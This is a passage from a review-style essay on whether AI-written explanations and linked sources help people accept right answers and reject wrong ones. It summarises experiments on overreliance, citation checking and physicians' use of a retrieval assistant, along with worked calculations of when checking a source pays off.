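The poorer performance during the task is a problem for the strongest version of the sceptical view. If any explanation were enough to persuade people, false reasons for correct advice should have done no harm at that stage. The content apparently mattered, although here it made people worse at using good advice. Spitzer and colleagues also describe an earlier bird-identification study by Morrison and co-workers, in which incorrect explanations misled people who knew nothing about birds.

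### Why bad reasons can persuade

One suggestion is that people are persuaded simply by being given a reason. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, cite a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to agree to a request if it came with a reason, whether good or bad. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which explanations similarly raised trust in an AI, in one case regardless of their quality.

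This could happen partly because people do not read closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) set out to study how the presentation of explanations affects trust. It assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed that they did not always do so. Someone who skips an explanation can still be swayed by the fact that the AI gave one, regardless of its quality.

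Among people who do read explanations, technical language can make an empty one seem complete. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular explanation was only that crushing candy can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

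Adding jargon to circular explanations raised average satisfaction from about 2.8 to 3.5. It had no effect on satisfaction with complete explanations, which described each step between cause and effect and scored about 4.4 without jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the unfamiliar terms fill it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction, so readers can't have been learning anything from them.

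No sound argument supports a false answer, so a model's explanation of one is perhaps more likely to contain a gap. If so, jargon would add more to the persuasiveness of wrong answers than of right ones. But the experiments measured satisfaction, and people can find an explanation satisfying without believing it.

Explanations may also persuade because they are easy to read. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency and propose that people take it as a sign that a text is true. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so fluency could raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. But fluency can't fully explain the effect, because readers found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained jargon, even though jargon often made explanations harder to understand.

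These illusions are fairly easy to weaken. The advantage of circular explanations with jargon shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. Both tasks force readers to look for the missing content, so the result fits the idea that jargon hides gaps in an explanation.

### Evidence that people can tell good reasons from bad

The best evidence against the sceptics' view comes from an economics experiment with human speakers. Graeber and colleagues asked people 15 financial questions, such as whether actively managed funds earn more than passive ones after fees, and recorded over 6,900 spoken explanations of their answers. The speakers were more likely to earn a bonus if their listeners answered correctly, so they had no reason to deceive anyone.

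Other participants first answered the questions themselves. They then learned a speaker's answer, with or without the recording, and could change their own. The table covers cases where the two answers conflicted and one was right.

| | Speaker's answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from wrong to right | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Difference | 19.7 points | 32.9 points |

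Explanations made people more willing to adopt right answers and had no effect on how often they adopted wrong ones. This contradicts the claim that explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. The pattern appeared in 14 of the 15 tasks and also among listeners who read a transcript.

But the result supports only half of the reply. If people could recognise bad reasons, hearing them should have made wrong answers less attractive, and it did not. Some bad arguments were very effective. The most common argument for the wrong answer about funds, that active managers can react quickly to the market, raised the rate of switching by more than 20 points compared with the answer alone.

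Listeners seem to have responded mainly to how rich an explanation was, meaning how detailed, well organised and specific it was. Explanations of right answers were considerably richer than those of wrong answers, and Graeber and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 60% of the difference in effect between the two. Argument quality accounts for at most 25%, even though 56% of the explanations for right answers contained a sound argument, compared with 5% of those for wrong answers.

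Richness was a useful clue because people who don't understand a question usually have less to say about it. Graeber and colleagues warn that this clue may fail where speakers want to persuade, since conspiracy theories can be very detailed. It may also fail with language models, which can write at length about anything. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, readers rated ChatGPT's justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically.

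Raw reasoning traces may preserve more of the clue than polished explanations do, because they can contain hesitations and changes of plan that a model leaves out when it justifies an answer it has already given. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw DeepSeek R1's full trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, much like the people who heard human speakers. It is unknown whether readers used the hesitations and changes of plan, and the resemblance could be a coincidence.

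## Whether sources do better than written explanations in the same experiment

If written explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, while documents let people check it, then people given documents should reject more wrong answers than people given a written explanation. To test this, researchers have to give both formats to similar people and use the same questions. Three experiments with language models come close to this design, and their results seem at first to conflict on how much harm a written explanation does.

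### Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 crowd workers each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. It took place in the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool one another, using facts from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

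The experiment had five groups of 16 people. One group saw only the claims. For each claim, the passages group also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system had found, almost 1,900 words in total. The explanation group saw a short text in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and its reasons, and a combined group saw both the paragraphs and this text. The last group saw two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

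ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| Shown with the claim | People correct when ChatGPT was right | People correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
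| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was similar, at 73% with passages and 74% with explanations, and people took one minute per claim with explanations compared with two and a half minutes with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who had no help.

People judged ChatGPT's answers eight points more accurately with the explanation than with the passages when ChatGPT was right, but 19 points less accurately when it was wrong. As with the highlighted steps, the explanation therefore improves overall accuracy only if the model is right often enough, in this case more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, but only because its prompt contained the ten paragraphs. Without them it was right 59.5% of the time, and at that rate people would have been more accurate overall with the passages,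 provided they still trusted the explanations as much.

However, the explanation group saw both ChatGPT's verdict and its reasons, while the passages group saw neither, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the verdict from those of the reasons. A verdict without reasons might have misled people too.

Seeing ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim made people less likely to accept its wrong judgments, but also less accurate on the claims it had judged correctly. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. ChatGPT's argument against the claim correctly gave his rank as fifth, but its argument for the claim repeated "third" and cited Wikipedia. A reader with only these two arguments cannot tell which rank is correct.

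The combined group could check the explanations against the passages, and its members often did. When they rejected a wrong explanation, they gave the passages as their reason 63.5% of the time. Yet they still accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts with the evidence on the screen. For 18.5% of the claims, the search had missed at least one necessary sentence. Because ChatGPT's explanations depended on the same search, it was right on only 68% of those claims, compared with 80% of the others, and people with passages also did worse on them.

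With only 16 people per group, the difference between 54% and 43% could be due to chance. The larger difference, between 54% with passages and 35% with explanations, is less likely to be due to chance.

### Twelve questions that most people get wrong

The experiment by Kim and colleagues that included the platypus question is a better test, because every participant saw the model's answer in every format. The team wrote 32 two-option questions based on National Geographic children's books and tried them on 50 people who had no help. They kept the 12 questions that fewer than half answered correctly. Participants therefore tended to start with a false belief, and a wrong answer from the model tended to confirm it.

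The explanations came from GPT-4o and the links from Perplexity, a search engine built on a language model, in the summer of 2024. Each answer with sources had three links to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. In August 2024, 308 American adults each judged one right and one wrong answer in each of four formats.

| Shown with the answer | People correct when the model was right | People correct when the model was wrong | Agreement gap |
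|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 3.0 points |

With sources, people accepted 73.4% of the right answers and 68.2% of the wrong ones, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. A negative gap means that people accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. This is unsurprising with questions that invite a particular mistake, so the changes in the gap between formats are more informative than the gaps themselves.

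Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was significant. This fits Reinhard and co-workers' experiment on confabulated answers, in which source-based explanations also helped. Written explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a general increase in reliance. On the raw figures, people also got modestly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but that improvement was not among the significant effects.

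Each percentage comes from 308 judgements, so chance could move any of the gaps by about seven points in either direction. Sources did better than explanations by nearly ten points, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. People accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers even with sources alone, the best format for catching errors.

Participants rated sources alone as a weaker justification than a written explanation. But they rated sources higher when the answer was right (an average of 4.45 out of 7) than when it was wrong (3.90), while their ratings of explanations did not depend on whether the answer was right.

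People took longer when answers came with sources, especially when the model was wrong. They spent 1.39 minutes on a wrong answer with sources and 0.89 minutes on one shown alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed a conflict between the answer and the linked page and took time to resolve it. In written responses, 45 people said they had gone against the model because of such a conflict.

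### How the model's accuracy changes the ranking

The model in this experiment was right half the time. To estimate which format would be best with a more accurate model, suppose that it is right with probability p and that people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Then

expected accuracy = p × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the model is wrong)

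For example, with sources alone and p at 0.7, this is 0.7 × 73.4 + 0.3 × 31.8, or 60.9%. The last row of the next table is for a person who agrees with every answer without reading anything.

| Format | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.5% | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Both | 51.5% | 62.9% | 74.2% |
| Always agreeing | 50.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

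Sources alone beat an explanation alone when p is below about 0.75, and they beat the two together when p is below about 0.57. The combination beats an explanation alone at every value of p, because people did better with it on both right and wrong answers. On these figures, a designer who already shows an explanation can add good sources without losing accuracy. Whether to then remove the explanation is a harder choice because it depends on p.

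People told right answers from wrong ones so poorly that reading the sources and thinking about them is the better policy only when the model's accuracy is between about 0.48 and 0.55. Above that range, always agreeing with the model beats every explanation format, and below it, always choosing the opposite of the model's answer does.

This doesn't make blind agreement a good policy, since overall accuracy treats every mistake as equally costly. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with advice on medicines. An explanation costs 14.6 more accepted errors per 100 wrong answers than sources do, and saves 4.8 rejections per 100 right ones. The two formats then do equal harm when

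4.8p = 3 × 14.6(1 − p)

so sources alone remain better than an explanation alone until the model is right 90% of the time. Always agreeing would beat sources alone only above 78%.

All these thresholds come from point estimates. The 4.8-point advantage of explanations on right answers could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 12 points. If it were 12 points, the accuracy threshold of 0.75 would fall to about 0.55. If it were zero, sources alone would beat an explanation alone whatever the model's accuracy.

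The calculation also applies only to questions as misleading as these 12. On ordinary questions, people would probably know enough to reject more of the wrong answers. Their behaviour might also change with a better model, because people who use a chatbot every day find out about some of its mistakes and may become more or less willing to accept its answers.

### What happened when people opened a source

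Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a linked source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. The others did so for some questions. People opened a source in 26% of the cases that offered any, about as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues report accuracy separately for these cases, which makes it possible to work out an agreement gap for each.

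| Case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 18.7 points |
| Sources shown, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 point |
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |

People who opened a source distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people who did not. This fits the argument for sources, but participants chose whether to open one. Those who did may have been more careful in general, or they may have opened it because they already doubted something in the answer.

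Even after opening a page, people still accepted 63% of wrong answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Two of its three links led to pages about Brazil and the third to a page about the continent's population. To reject a wrong "yes", a reader had to find a number on each of two pages and compare them. Many real sources are harder to use than the roaming passage in the earlier example, which stated the rule in a single sentence.

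In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while a researcher watched, and they opened sources far more often, in 64% of cases. In 11 cases, participants reached a correct answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked sources. For one question, participants had to find how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its result at first but found the mistake by checking the sources. The question looked like pure arithmetic, but the error was in a premise that could be checked against a document.

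### Explanations that contradict themselves

A written explanation can also reveal an error without any outside document. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim's main experiment contained statements that could not all be true. The platypus explanation mentioned echidnas. The Brazil explanation gave the answer "yes", then put the country's population at 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for South America. The third described skin as having a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

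Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one, a significant difference. With no explanation, they accepted 73%. A contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation, but most people either missed it or did not let it change their answer. The experiment by Friedman and colleagues had a similar result when the model's steps led to a different conclusion from the one it gave.

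Because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Si's participants provide independent evidence that contradictions help people spot wrong answers. When people who saw only an explanation correctly rejected it, they cited a contradiction as their reason 41% of the time. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

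People who also had the Wikipedia passages mentioned contradictions in only 16% of such cases, because most used the passages instead. Readers seem to look for contradictions mainly when they have nothing else to check an explanation against.

As a warning sign, a contradiction is reliable but rare. None of the 12 explanations for right answers in Kim's experiment contained one, so finding one was always a good reason to reject the answer. Finding none meant much less, since nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were consistent too. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the chance that an answer with a consistent explanation is right is

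12 ÷ (12 + 9) = 57%

which is only slightly better than the 50% a reader would start with.

Contradictions may be rarer still in everyday use. Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend, so it sometimes had to justify a false answer while it had the correct facts available, and it included those facts in its explanation. A model that answers wrongly because it lacks the correct fact can't contradict itself in this way. However, the researchers note that ChatGPT's texts were similar when they simply asked it the question.

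They also suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for the reader. Nobody tested this in the experiment, and it carries the same risk as flagging doubtful steps in a chain of reasoning.

### Evidence in the same window

In Kim's experiment, people had to leave the page and search a website to check an answer. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made checking much easier in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, each with an AI's verdict and a percentage for how certain it was. Two boxes below these opened to show short documents the AI had used. The AI was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, and it was right about four of the eight claims. One of its mistakes was to label as true the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics.

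Participants imagined they had to publish verdicts on the claims. For each claim, they chose to use the AI's prediction or do more research. One group saw only the verdict and the certainty score. Another also read reasons for the verdict that quoted or summarised the documents. A third group read an explanation of which passages had made the AI more or less certain.

| Explanation | Right advice used | Wrong advice used | Agreement gap | Opened both documents for every claim |
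|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong advice (p = 0.307 in the published version, a chapter of Sun's thesis). Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information.

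In a trial run, participants had to decide for themselves whether each claim was true. The documents were so easy to use that participants often read them and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true may not need the AI's explanation if they have two short, relevant documents.

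The certainty score clearly affected whether people used a prediction, although it gave no information about whether the prediction was correct. People used 63% of the predictions with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, even though they could open the documents with a click. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high and low scores were equally common among right and wrong predictions.

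### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Explanations increased overreliance in Kim's experiment and apparently not in Warren's. Warren's results cannot establish that having the documents in the window prevented an increase, because every group had them.

The much lower acceptance of wrong answers, about 36% compared with 68% to 83% in Kim's experiment, is not good evidence either. In the experiment with the 36% rate, participants who felt unsure could choose to do more research, which counted as not following the AI. In Kim's experiment, unsure participants had to pick one of two answers, and their own guess usually matched the model's mistake. The claims also differed, and a cautious reader might hesitate over a statement about "all" tea bags without opening a source.

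Looking at what an explanation adds within each experiment is more useful. The next table shows how much acceptance rose when people saw an explanation in addition to what the comparison group saw. For Warren's experiment, the table uses the reasons for the verdict because they are closest to the explanations in the other two experiments.

| Experiment | What the comparison group saw | Change for right answers | Change for wrong answers |
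|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | +26 points | +14 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Bare answer | +11.0 points | +4.6 points |
| Si and colleagues | Passages, no AI verdict | +8 points | +11 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer with links | +6.5 points | +8.7 points |
| Warren and colleagues | Verdict with documents | +3.3 points | +4.0 points |

(The comparison groups in Si's experiment saw no verdict from ChatGPT, so for them "acceptance" means that their answer happened to match it.)

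On this view the experiments hardly conflict. An explanation raised acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones when people had no documents, but in all three experiments where they had documents, it raised acceptance of wrong answers at least as much. Perhaps an explanation gives useful information to people who have nothing else, but mostly just persuades them once the evidence is available. However, the differences between the last two columns are small in the bottom three rows, and any one of them could easily be due to chance.

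Warren's result is also too imprecise to rule out the effects that Kim and colleagues found. Each of Warren's groups made about 276 judgements of wrong advice, so the true effect behind the four-point increase could be anywhere from about minus 4 to plus 12 points. Both of Kim's increases for wrong answers fall within that range. Warren's non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that explanations do no harm.

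Better access to sources could still have a real benefit. Explanations made Warren's participants less likely to open both documents for every claim (57%, down from 83%), but their agreement gap barely changed. This may be because the explanations quoted the documents and referred to them by number, so readers knew which one to open and what to look for. In Kim's experiment, ChatGPT's explanations were written separately from the links beneath them, so readers could not tell which link was supposed to support which sentence.

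*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for close links of this kind in data analysis. It presents a chatbot that answers questions about how people use a website. When users point at a number in an answer, they see the steps and intermediate results behind it. In one example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users in South Africa leave an online shop between filling a basket and paying. The steps show that 67.3% of all mobile visitors from that country filled a basket and 36% reached the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share of all these visitors. Among those who filled a basket, about 47% left (31.3 ÷ 67.3). A manager who took 31.3% to be that share would underestimate the problem.

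Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. In one, every claim was correct, and people rated claims with these citations as more accurate than claims with no explanation. In the other, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with computer code or with no explanation. Both changes are in the desired direction, but the two experiments used different tasks, and rating a claim's accuracy is not the same as deciding whether to accept an answer. The citations also combine a source with a chain of steps, so the results do not show which part helped.

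### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether easy access to evidence removes the harm from explanations, researchers would need to vary both the access and the explanations in one experiment. Everybody would see the AI's answer. A third of the participants would get no evidence, a third would get links to web pages, and a third would see the relevant passages from those pages in the window. Half of each group would also get a written explanation.

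The questions should be a random sample of the questions people ask chatbots, paired with a current model's answers, including its mistakes. That would avoid both the common misconceptions in Kim's questions and the artificial accuracy of 50%. All participants would first say which answer they thought was right, and then whether they wanted to do more research, so that researchers would not mistake caution for skill at spotting errors.

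If Warren and colleagues are right, the explanation should lead people given links to accept more wrong answers, but have a smaller effect or none on people who see passages in the window. If the increase is about the same in both groups, the apparent conflict between the existing experiments probably comes from differences in their questions and response options, and from chance.

Such a study would need about 2,300 judgements of wrong answers per group, more than eight times as many as in Warren's experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point increase in the acceptance of wrong answers, from 35.5% to 39.5%. Showing that the increase is smaller with passages than with links would require even more. Random sampling would also raise the total number of judgements needed, because a model that is right 90% of the time gives a wrong answer to only one question in ten.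 The researchers could reduce this total by showing wrong answers more often than they occur and then weighting the results by the model's real accuracy, as in the calculation above.

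## Whether users check the sources or only count them as a good sign

A passage shown on the screen can help people spot a wrong answer only if they read it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link in about a quarter of the cases that offered one. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports similarly low rates of hovering over references and clicking on them, below 25% for each of several chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People were still satisfied with the answers, even from systems such as Qwen whose references were less accurate.

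### Two ways a citation can change a judgement

Suppose the chatbot that wrongly promises prepaid customers free roaming also links to the provider's help pages. One customer opens the link, finds the sentence about prepaid plans and rejects the answer. Another sees the link, assumes an answer with a source is probably right, and accepts it. The link changed both customers' judgements, but only the first used the information on the page.

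Treating a citation as a sign of quality makes sense when good answers have citations more often than bad ones. If a chatbot adds links to nearly every answer, right or wrong, the presence of a link can't help users tell which answers are right. Users who check sources also behave differently from those who only count them as a good sign when something is wrong with the citation.

| Citation | Reader who checks it | Reader who only notices it |
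|---|---|---|
| Supports a right answer | Accepts more readily | Accepts more readily |
| Leads to an irrelevant page | Gains no reason to accept, and may become suspicious | Accepts more readily |
| Leads to a page that does not exist | Becomes suspicious | Accepts more readily |
| Contradicts a wrong answer | Rejects it | Accepts more readily |

Researchers can attach bad citations to answers to test whether users check the sources or only count them as a good sign. If users check, they should trust an answer with bad citations less than one with good citations, and no more than one with none.

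### Random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot that used GPT-4 ten questions of their own choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five, shown as small numbers after the text. Some participants who saw citations got web pages that a Google search had found for the answer, and the rest got pages taken at random from other people's questions. Hovering over a number showed the page's address.

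People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. According to Ding and colleagues, even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. People therefore seem to do some checking of the sources and also to count their presence as a good sign.

Random and relevant citations looked the same on screen until someone hovered over a citation number, which people did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Any real effect of relevance on trust must therefore have come from those few answers, or from suspicion that spread to later ones. The difference in trust could also reflect differences between the people in the two groups. The main test of citations treats some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes the results look more certain than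 they are.

Participants who hovered over a citation trusted the answer less. Answers with random citations that participants had checked got an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. We would expect this if people judge answers by checking the sources, since an irrelevant page adds no support. However, participants chose when to check, and Ding and colleagues expected doubt to lead to checking. The lower ratings may therefore reflect doubts participants already had rather than an effect of checking.

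### Broken links and a source about the wrong problem

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults the same nine responses from Google's AI search feature, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Some saw only the text, and others also saw clickable references. All participants rated each response for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

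References raised the trust score by 0.09 points, a small but significant effect. For seven of the nine responses, Li and Aral also made a version in which one reference was broken or irrelevant. The bad reference lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. They conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid.

The data support a narrower claim because the researchers replaced only one reference in each response and left any others intact. A reader who opened an intact reference would have found nothing wrong, and an answer whose references were all fake might have done worse. The margin of error also allows for a drop of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the references had added.

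In one unaltered response, Google's system answered a question about how governments fight inflation by listing higher spending and tax cuts, which are measures against deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so the title alone was enough to reveal the mistake. Even so, this was one of only three topics on which references significantly raised trust.

People with references spent an average of about six seconds longer on each response, enough time to read 25 words at 250 words a minute. They also made about one extra click for every three responses. Some may have read a page properly while most read nothing, but few can have compared the sources with the text in any detail.

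Neither experiment measured whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and a slightly higher trust score may not change their decisions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw links but didn't open them accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no links, although those who didn't open them may differ from the other participants in other ways.

### Physicians who had to judge each source

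Even people who read the source can still misjudge the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. The physicians used CORA, a retrieval-based assistant built on Meta's open model Llama-4 Scout. CORA answered multiple-choice questions and cited passages from guidelines and a textbook.

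Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. Before giving a final answer, they had to mark every passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer. They therefore had to do more than notice that a citation was there, though they could still read it carelessly.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The next table covers the cases where the physician and CORA at first disagreed and one of them was right, split by whether the physician judged at least one passage supportive.

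| | Supportive passage | No supportive passage |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians found a supportive passage more often when CORA was right (71%, 121 of 171 cases) than when it was wrong (48%, 23 of 48). But when they found one, they followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. They blame the display of citations for making wrong answers look well founded, rather than the physicians' judgement of the passages. A passage can name the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

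The study can't show that a supportive-looking citation caused resistance to wrong advice to fall from 92% to 35%, because the physicians rated the support and the researchers did not assign it. The physicians' opinions of the answer may have shaped their ratings. A physician already leaning towards CORA's answer may have read the passage generously, while one sure of another answer may have read the same passage strictly.

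The analysis of resistance also uses only 48 decisions. The true rate of resistance could plausibly be from 17% to 53% with a supportive passage, and from 79% to 100% without one. These ranges don't overlap, so the association is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Because every physician saw citations, the study does not show how they would have treated CORA's answers without them. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment in which right and wrong answers appear with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage.

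### When checking is worth the effort

People may rarely click on sources because checking them takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits. They can accept the AI's answer, check it with the help of the explanation, or solve the problem alone. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, people check when an explanation makes checking much easier than solving the problem, or when a right answer is worth more to them.

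They tested this with mazes like the one in Fok and Weld's argument. Participants had to pick the true exit from four, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the line saves little work there.

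Another group read the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). These directions contained the same information as the line, but following them through a large maze is tedious, and this group accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. In a separate experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

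The account fits a simple rule. Checking pays when

q × d × L > c × t

where q is the chance, as the user sees it, that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, c is the value of a minute of the user's time and t is the number of minutes the check takes.

Suppose the prepaid customer thinks the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and that the help page would reveal an error 80% of the time. A wrong answer would cost €3 in roaming fees, and the customer values time at 20 cents a minute. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × €3, or 24 cents, the value of 72 seconds of the customer's time. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,000-word help page takes four minutes, while reading the two sentences that answer the question, 13 words in total, takes about three seconds.

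| Loss from a wrong answer | Suspected chance of error | Time worth spending | Four-minute page | Three-second quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3 | 10% | 1.2 minutes | Skip | Read |
| €12 | 10% | 4.8 minutes | Read | Read |
| €12 | 5% | 2.4 minutes | Skip | Read |

The first row shows that ignoring a link can be sensible. The last two rows show how counting a link as a good sign can discourage people from checking it. If the link's presence lowers the customer's suspected chance of error from 10% to 5%, the customer no longer has enough reason to open it. Li and Aral's data are consistent with this, since people who trusted a response more spent slightly less time on it, about one second less for each point of trust.

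People also choose how thoroughly to check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer, and others stopped at the first source that agreed with it. Even Si's participants, who were given ten Wikipedia paragraphs, must mostly have skimmed them, because they spent two and a half minutes on each claim and reading all 1,900 words would have taken more than seven.

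The mazes are a favourable case for this account because every wrong answer came with a visible error, and anyone can recognise a wall. A physician may read a highlighted passage quickly and still misjudge what it proves. In the formula, that is a low d rather than a high t, so making the source quicker to read doesn't fix it.

### Designs that make checking cheaper

Quoting the relevant passage is the most obvious way to save the reader time. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging AI answers: the full PDF, the passages that a search had retrieved, and an explanation by a language model. Retrieved passages produced generally good results. Participants detected errors less well with the model's explanation, although they did not trust it more than the other aids. In the experiments by Si and by Kim, written explanations also led people to accept more wrong answers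 than sources did.

Passages seem to work less well for long answers. When the AI's answer was a list or a summary, people were somewhat less accurate with passages than with the full PDF. A likely reason is that a few passages can confirm that each item on a list is correct but not that the list is complete.

Highlighting can save even more time, but its effect depends on what it marks. The blue line in the maze experiment marked the error itself. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the colours marked facts that a solution had copied correctly from the question, and people accepted more wrong answers. CORA's highlights marked sentences relevant to the question or to any of the answer options. All the physicians saw these highlights, so there is no way to tell whether they helped.

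Factuality markings go further by rating individual statements. Li and Aral tested a version in which green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. The researchers assigned the colours themselves after looking for evidence online. The markings lowered trust in the response by 0.16 points. Showing only the orange marks lowered it by 0.34 points more than showing both colours did.

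This effect is larger than that of references, but it isn't clearly an improvement. Ideally, people would trust the green statements more and the orange ones less, but a single score for the whole response cannot show whether they did. They also spent five seconds less on each response and clicked less, so the colours probably did not prompt them to investigate. Some may have taken the orange marks as a warning about the whole response, just as others take a link as a recommendation of the whole response.

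A tool called U-Lens instead tries to direct the reader's effort by picking out and ranking the doubtful parts of a long answer. It gives background on each part and options for what to do about it. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked long answers under a limited budget, once with the tool and once with simple confidence markings. With U-Lens, they verified more efficiently, divided their effort better and found the work less demanding. The study did not compare U-Lens with plain text or quoted sources, and 18 people are too few to say much about the size of its advantage over confidence markings.

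### How often citations support the claim

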